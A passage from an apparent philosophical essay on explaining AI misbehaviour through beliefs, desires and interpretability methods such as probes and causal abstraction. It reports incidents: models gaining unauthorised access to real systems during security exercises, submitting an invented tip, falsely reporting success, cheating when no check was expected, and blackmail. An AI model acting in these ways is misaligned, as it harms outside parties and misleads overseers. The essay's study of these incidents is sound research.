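The invented description suggests that the model may have treated the tip as an exercise, as Gemini treated its duties under the White House. Someone trying to mislead detectives would have needed a description to match, whereas someone producing a sample of what people write on such forms might well include the phrase. If the model instead believed that officers would read the tip as genuine, it was lying. Investigators could try to separate these explanations on a copy of the page, for example by adding a sentence saying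 that a detective reads every message and seeing whether the model still submits one. They would need a copy because a live website can't be put back as it was. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that the ability to rerun an incident, which this method requires, is far from guaranteed outside the laboratory.

### Real or simulated?

Anthropic withdrew its published explanation of one of the earlier incidents. In July 2026 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic first explained the models' actions by saying that they believed the real systems were part of the simulation. It cited their chains of thought, in which they repeatedly wrote this.

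Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the run, one at a time and out of context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these pieces came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent.

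The investigators then returned to two points early in the run and edited what the model had just seen. At the point where the model was about to commit to its harmful plan, they added stronger signs that the system was real. This raised the share of continuations acknowledging that the system might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share that went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had gone ahead only because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the action rarer.

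The first explanation can still be defended. The edits may have changed what the model wrote without changing what it believed, and when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route. On this reading, the model believed it was in a simulation until it met evidence it could not explain away. But that leaves open why the belief was so hard to change, when copies of the same model read the same evidence correctly. Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on.

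The company's second charge is recklessness, which a small calculation can make more precise. Suppose an agent values completing a step at $B$, and harm to a real system would cost $H$ by its own standards. If it thinks the system is real with probability $p$, it should go ahead only when

$$B > pH, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{B}{H}.$$

An agent that cares a lot about harm has a low threshold for stopping, so it stops at the first serious doubt. Mythos 5 behaved like an agent with a threshold close to 1, which stops only when it is almost certain it will cause harm. Calling this behavior reckless still explains it by belief and desire, but blames weak concern for the people who might be harmed rather than a false belief.

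A third finding is hard to explain by either beliefs or desires. The investigators inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped in 90 per cent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent when three did. The reminder was equally clear and binding in each case. Anthropic calls this momentum and observed the same pattern in two other incidents. People can also be carried along by a course of action, but we normally cite that to explain why someone did not act on their beliefs and desires.

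The other models needed different explanations, although the incidents looked alike. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its belief about permission affected what it did. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, apparently from a decent motive. When Anthropic reran parts of its session, however, the model carried on in most of the continuations. Its realisation may have led it to stop on that occasion, but it would be a mistake to expect the same next time.

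### Motives that no single run contains

Forensics aims to explain one alarming act, but much of its best evidence comes from many runs. For example, models sometimes report success on work that has failed. They may know that it failed, or they may be bad at judging their own work. The chain of thought often doesn't help, since it may contain only a remark that it is time to summarise the results. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that telling these explanations apart using a single run seems very difficult, and that the answer is "maybe undefined". If, across many runs, false reports become more common when tasks are harder, supervision is weaker or the model has more to gain, investigators can say that the model has a motive for them.

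"Undefined" is a stronger claim than "unknown". It rests partly on the essay's definition of motivations as simple factors that help to explain behaviour across many contexts, which the essay describes as similar to Dennett's intentional stance. Under this definition, a single run has no motive of its own. The essay also gives a reason that does not depend on the definition, and credits it mainly to Jack Lindsey. One circuit in a network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it, or the model might have a belief at one token and lack it at the next. The question of whether such a model knew that it was doing wrong may have no yes-or-no answer.

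Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That rate alone doesn't show whether a general recklessness lay behind all nine or each had a different cause. To find out, investigators have to examine the runs individually. Anthropic studied one in depth and then looked at the other eight.

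Motives can sometimes be attributed to single runs, though. At one point in the run in which DeepSeek v4 Pro spoiled the charts, news of a working test stopped the cheating, while equally prominent but irrelevant news did not. That result concerns this run's own history up to that point, so it supports saying that the model went ahead *on this occasion* because it expected no check. In the email study, ruling out any risk to investors lowered Kimi K2.5's rate of warnings from 65 to 54 per cent, which makes concern for investors a factor in what the model tends to do. In any particular email with a warning, however, that concern might have been decisive, one influence among several, or absent.

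## Does partial access to a model's workings favour one kind of explanation?

Researchers may never learn from reruns alone whether concern for investors produced a particular email. They can also examine the activations behind that email, and some philosophers expect this access to support explanations that cite beliefs and desires. Others think it will make such explanations unnecessary, or that it matters less than carefully studying what models do.

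### Plenty of numbers, little behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether models have beliefs and desires into two: whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act. In the version published in 2026, they answer yes to the first question and leave the second open.

Their main example of representation is the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. Flexible probes, which can pick up more complicated patterns than simple ones, read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers edited the activations for a square, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so it was using this information. The training data also left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening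 moves, yet the network did equally well on those games, so it can't have memorised them.

The evidence about dispositions is weaker, because a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation involves a different agent. Another is that a model has one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it is willing to lie. Coding agents that plan and carry out long tasks are better evidence of stable aims than conversations. But their goals come from users, and a typical agent starts each session with no memory of the last.

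Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists are in a better position than interpretationists to settle the matter. We have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". The access is perfect only in that researchers can record every number, since they can't yet say what most of the numbers represent. The claim is therefore a prediction about what researchers will learn. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that instability is a problem for representationalists too, because a state that guided a model under one wording but not another would hardly count as a belief.

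Internal access could still help to choose between their two replies. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a company is sound and in another that it is failing. Finding the same internal assessment of the company both times would suggest a stable belief and one false statement. Finding different assessments would suggest that the model had no settled view, or that the two conversations did involve different believers.

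### What a log of thoughts would need

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believed and desired. Researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a language model, though nobody has them about a person. Chalmers therefore proposes thought logging, in which a second system would read a model's computations and list its attitudes over time. For a system playing chess, a very simple log might record the goal of winning, a judgement held with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

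A complete log of a model's attitudes would be endless, because anyone who believes that it is raining also believes, in a sense, that it is raining or Karl is in Rome, and any other claim could replace the one about Karl. The log would have to be limited to active judgements or to the attitudes that matter most. Producing it would also require a theory of how to infer attitudes from computations. Most such theories rely on what information a state carries about the world, how the system uses the state, or both, but none is complete.

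To explain a single output, we would need the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, an addition Chalmers calls reason logging. Without those links, a log of Davidson's poisoner would list both the wish to spare Charles pain and the wish to be rid of him, and we still wouldn't know which one the poisoner acted on.

Chalmers reviews four existing methods and finds that each supplies only part of a log. One, causal tracing, disrupts the activations for a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restores them in one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the answer "Paris".

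| Method | What it could contribute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Where a model stores a particular fact | It handles one chosen fact at a time, and no goals |
| Probes | Whether the model represents a given proposition as true | Someone must choose the proposition and know the right answers for the training examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active concepts | How the concepts combine, and whether the model believes or wants the result |
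| Chain of thought | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | It may be false or leave out important attitudes |

Even a successful edit to a stored fact can change some of a model's answers and not others. After researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Other researchers have made some progress on combining concepts. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match them, which let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This works only for kinds of fact that the researchers choose in advance.

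Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since produced verbal descriptions of activations. These are closer to a log, because they are open-ended and can mention goals, but they are not yet reliable enough to serve as one.

### What the fish were sensing

Friedman and Duede doubt that even perfect internal access would be enough. A probe would give the same reading whether a model believed a statement or merely accepted it, as a barrister accepts a client's innocence, so researchers also have to observe what the model does in other situations. They make a similar point about desire. Someone who wants a thing tends to notice what bears on getting it and to choose options that lead to it, and researchers can check for both by giving a model choices and watching what it does.

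New techniques had let neuroscientists record and control circuits in great detail, but in 2017 Krakauer and colleagues warned that this would not explain behaviour unless researchers also studied the behaviour carefully. For example, someone who examined an ostrich feather by itself would never work out that flight exists.

Their example of electric fish is more detailed. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field around their own bodies. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching fish hunt that such broad signals were mainly a form of communication, whereas prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that their earlier experiments had missed.

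The story supports studying behaviour first, but it ends with the discovery of a mechanism inside the fish. Similarly, researchers used Claude's odd answer of 491 to work out which numbers to look for inside the model. Friedman and Duede accept that internal tools can produce important results, though they don't expect these to be the largest contribution.

They would rather answer practical questions, such as when to trust a model, by varying its training, prompts and tools, and how much of a conversation it retains. They would mostly set aside whether it has mental states. This is a good way to find out what a model tends to do, but it is less useful for deciding which of several tendencies produced one email. Behaviour in many situations can show whether a state is more like a belief or an acceptance, but explaining this email also requires knowing whether the state was active and had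 an effect on this run.

### "It's just matrix multiplication"

If researchers could trace every step from the legal review to the warning, a critic might say there was nothing left for a belief to explain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that this argument works only if accepting the mechanical explanation means rejecting the one that cites a belief, and the mechanical explanation is the better of the two.

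Explanations of a model's output by activations and by beliefs do not obviously compete, since explanations by neurons and by beliefs seem compatible in people. A critic must say why the two levels conflict only in a machine, or give up explaining people by their beliefs too. The critic might argue that if the activations are enough to produce the warning, a belief would be a second sufficient cause of it. But the same argument applies to neurons and beliefs in people. Davidson's answer is that the mental event and the physical event are one event under two descriptions, and this answer is as available for models as it is for people.

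Saying that a model only predicts the next token doesn't rule out that it reasons. The ability to reason helps in predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", so training on prediction may be how a model learned to reason. If so, the training and the reasoning can both help explain what the model did.

Simplicity should decide only between explanations that are otherwise equally good. Critics usually prefer the mechanical explanation because it assumes less, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "it multiplied matrices" fits any output. People say it after they have seen the output, and it does not help them predict the next one, which is the same complaint that critics make about beliefs and desires. But someone who says that a model passed a test because it can work out what other people believe is committed to predictions about how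 it will do on other tests of that ability.

This reply is convincing against a slogan, but less so against a detailed mechanism. If researchers could explain how a model edits emails as briefly and accurately as the formulas explain the network that adds modulo 113, attributing a wish to protect investors might add very little. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one in terms of attitudes. He thinks explanations in terms of attitudes will still be useful, because people can follow them, they can capture generalisations that the algorithm obscures, and they give the system's reasons.

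Knowing how a model works does undermine some claims about its mind. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, and Grzankowski and colleagues think this plausibly gives a complete and competing explanation of why models say they are conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* extends the worry to a model's reports of its other mental states. If Kimi K2.5 says it wanted to protect investors, its training would make that sentence likely whether or not it had the wish. The worry does not apply to the evidence from the experiment on recipients, which does not depend on what the model says about itself.

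The same paper adds that some psychological concepts are tied to a particular mechanism. People who report having no mental images can often still judge whether one object is a rotated version of another. We say that they do this without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery, so discovering how a system does the task can rule imagery out. The concepts of belief and desire are much less tied to any mechanism. If that is right, discovering that a model works by matrix multiplication is no reason to deny that it has beliefs and desires.

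### Grammar rules and a dog's snout

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that models have beliefs and desires, but deny that studying their internal workings is the way to discover them. They think finding a suitable internal state is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a mental state.

To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with the rules of grammar. She speaks by adapting sentences she remembers, without consulting the module. At quiet moments, the module checks these shortcuts and corrects any that break the rules. They say that she is following the rules, though a scientist who recorded her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts. The corrections could even come from other people. Likewise, a model might reason logically even if nobody can find the rules of logic in its activations.

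This account of following a rule is plausible, but it is less helpful for explaining a single act. The module, which Dretske would call a structuring cause, explains why her sentences are usually grammatical, but the shortcuts produced the sentence she has just spoken. Someone who asks which belief led to the warning wants to know what produced it on that run. If good enough tools found no trace of the belief there, that would be evidence that it didn't cause the warning, even if it had shaped the model's habits during training.

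Cappelen and Dever's example against sufficiency comes from image recognition. Researchers find the picture that most strongly activates a unit, notice that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the researchers supplied the label "snout". If the neurons that were active whenever you thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, nobody would conclude that you were thinking about Argentina.

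The objection is strong against labels based only on how something looks, but weaker when researchers use a label to predict what will happen if they change the state. For example, when they replaced Claude's features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Cappelen and Dever allow that internal findings might support conclusions about content if someone added a philosophical argument, and the theory of causal abstraction offers one.

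### Two pairs of pictures

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this theory to say when a network is carrying out a particular procedure, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Their example is a test that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One procedure is to check the first pair, check the second, and compare the results. Let $B_1$ be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't; $B_2$ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is yes when $B_1=B_2$.

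Here is a small network for the task, simplified from one of theirs. Each picture is coded as 0 or 1, and $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the codes. The network computes

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),$$

$$h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3),$$

$$y=\big|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)\big|,$$

and answers yes when $y=0$. No single unit corresponds to $B_1$. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it doesn't, so perhaps the two units together play the part of $B_1$.

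To test this, we run the network on one set of pictures and replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values for another set.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | $h_1,h_2$ | $h_3,h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | no |
| Donor | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Original with $h_1,h_2$ from the donor | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

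If the two units play the role of $B_1$, the network should now respond as if its first pair did not match. Neither pair would then match, so the network should answer yes. It does, although it answers no to each set of pictures by itself. The swap makes the two units misrepresent the first pair, so the network's answer is wrong. Geiger and colleagues include the possibility of such errors among the requirements for representation, along with carrying information and being useful in the task.

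In general, they require that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the simple procedure, $i$ is a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the procedure. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into the procedure's terms. The equation means that changing the network, running it and translating its state gives the same result as making the matching change to the procedure and running that.

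Networks that learn the task from examples are messier. In one of them, researchers found no group of units that played the part of $B_1$. They succeeded when they looked at weighted mixtures of units, which amounts to rotating the space of activations before dividing it up. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the translation between network and procedure can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network that solves a task counts as carrying out every procedure for solving it.

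A successful swap is therefore weak evidence if researchers needed a contrived translation to get it. Geiger and colleagues would still say that the network carries out the procedure, but they think this will often explain little. A good explanation should also help to predict new cases. If a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces is following the general procedure, she should be able to do it with arrows that point up or down. Researchers can test a network in the same way, and a procedure that exists only in a contrived translation is unlikely to predict how the network handles new cases.

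### Could a belief pass the test for one email?

We can write the explanation of the warning as a procedure with two variables. One records whether the model thinks investors know about the client, and the other records whether it wants them to know. The procedure adds a warning if the model wants investors to know and thinks they don't.

To test the first variable on a particular run, researchers would copy the run up to just before the warning. They would replace the activations that seem to represent "investors don't know" with those from a run where the company has already briefed investors. If the explanation is right, a warning should become less likely. Because outputs are sampled, researchers would need to continue the altered copy many times to estimate the probability of a warning. Editing the files at the same point could show that this news mattered to the run, but the swap would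 also show which internal state carried it.

So a belief could pass the test for one output, meaning that the state present on this run made the warning more likely. The desire needs a separate test, because a model trying to protect investors and a model that feared a fraud charge would both have less reason to warn investors who already knew. Researchers could swap in the state produced by a lawyer's assurance that the company has no duty to disclose. If the model was trying to protect investors, the warning should remain about as likely as before.

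Whether the first state counts as a belief also depends on how it behaves in other runs. The same activations should have suitable effects when the model answers an investor's question or writes a report for the board, and they should change with the evidence, not just with the stakes. An explanation of this one warning therefore relies on both general facts about what the state does and evidence of what it did in this case.

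Nobody has yet run this test on a wish to protect investors. In the closest experiment, editing a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations changed how often the model chose odd numbers, but the effect was fragile.

### A circuit that disapproves

The test assumes that a model has one view of what it is doing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Jack Lindsey doubts this, because one circuit might drive an act while another represents disapproval of it.

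Suppose the model leaves the warning out of the email, and researchers find an internal state that represents the omission as deceptive. When they swap this state for a neutral one, the model is just as likely to leave the warning out. The state carries information about the omission, but the model did not use that information in deciding what to write. It is hard to say whether this model *knew* that it was deceiving investors.

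People also act against their own judgement. A smoker can light a cigarette while believing that she shouldn't, and other things she does, such as hiding the packet from her children, show that she believes it. Researchers could likewise check whether the disapproving state affects anything else, such as the model's answer to a later question or an attempt to conceal what it left out. If it does, there is a good case for saying that the model knew and went ahead anyway. A state that affects nothing may still be evidence about the model, but it doesn't support that explanation.

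In an intermediate case, the state might shape what the model says about deception in general but never affect what it does with a company's files. A thought log could record both facts, but they would not provide a yes-or-no answer. The essay also notes that the underlying network may influence an output in ways the Assistant character is not aware of. If so, it could be a mistake to infer from one act of blackmail that the character is unethical.

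The essay's definition of a motive avoids this difficulty because it concerns behaviour in many situations. A model could be reliably more willing to mislead people when nobody is checking, even if no state on any single run amounted to a decision to mislead them. Looking inside such a model would give evidence against explaining a single act by a belief and a desire, but not against the general explanation. But if researchers found that one state drove the act, responded to evidence and also shaped what the model said about the act, they would have better evidence for the model's reasons on that occasion than we usually have for another person's.
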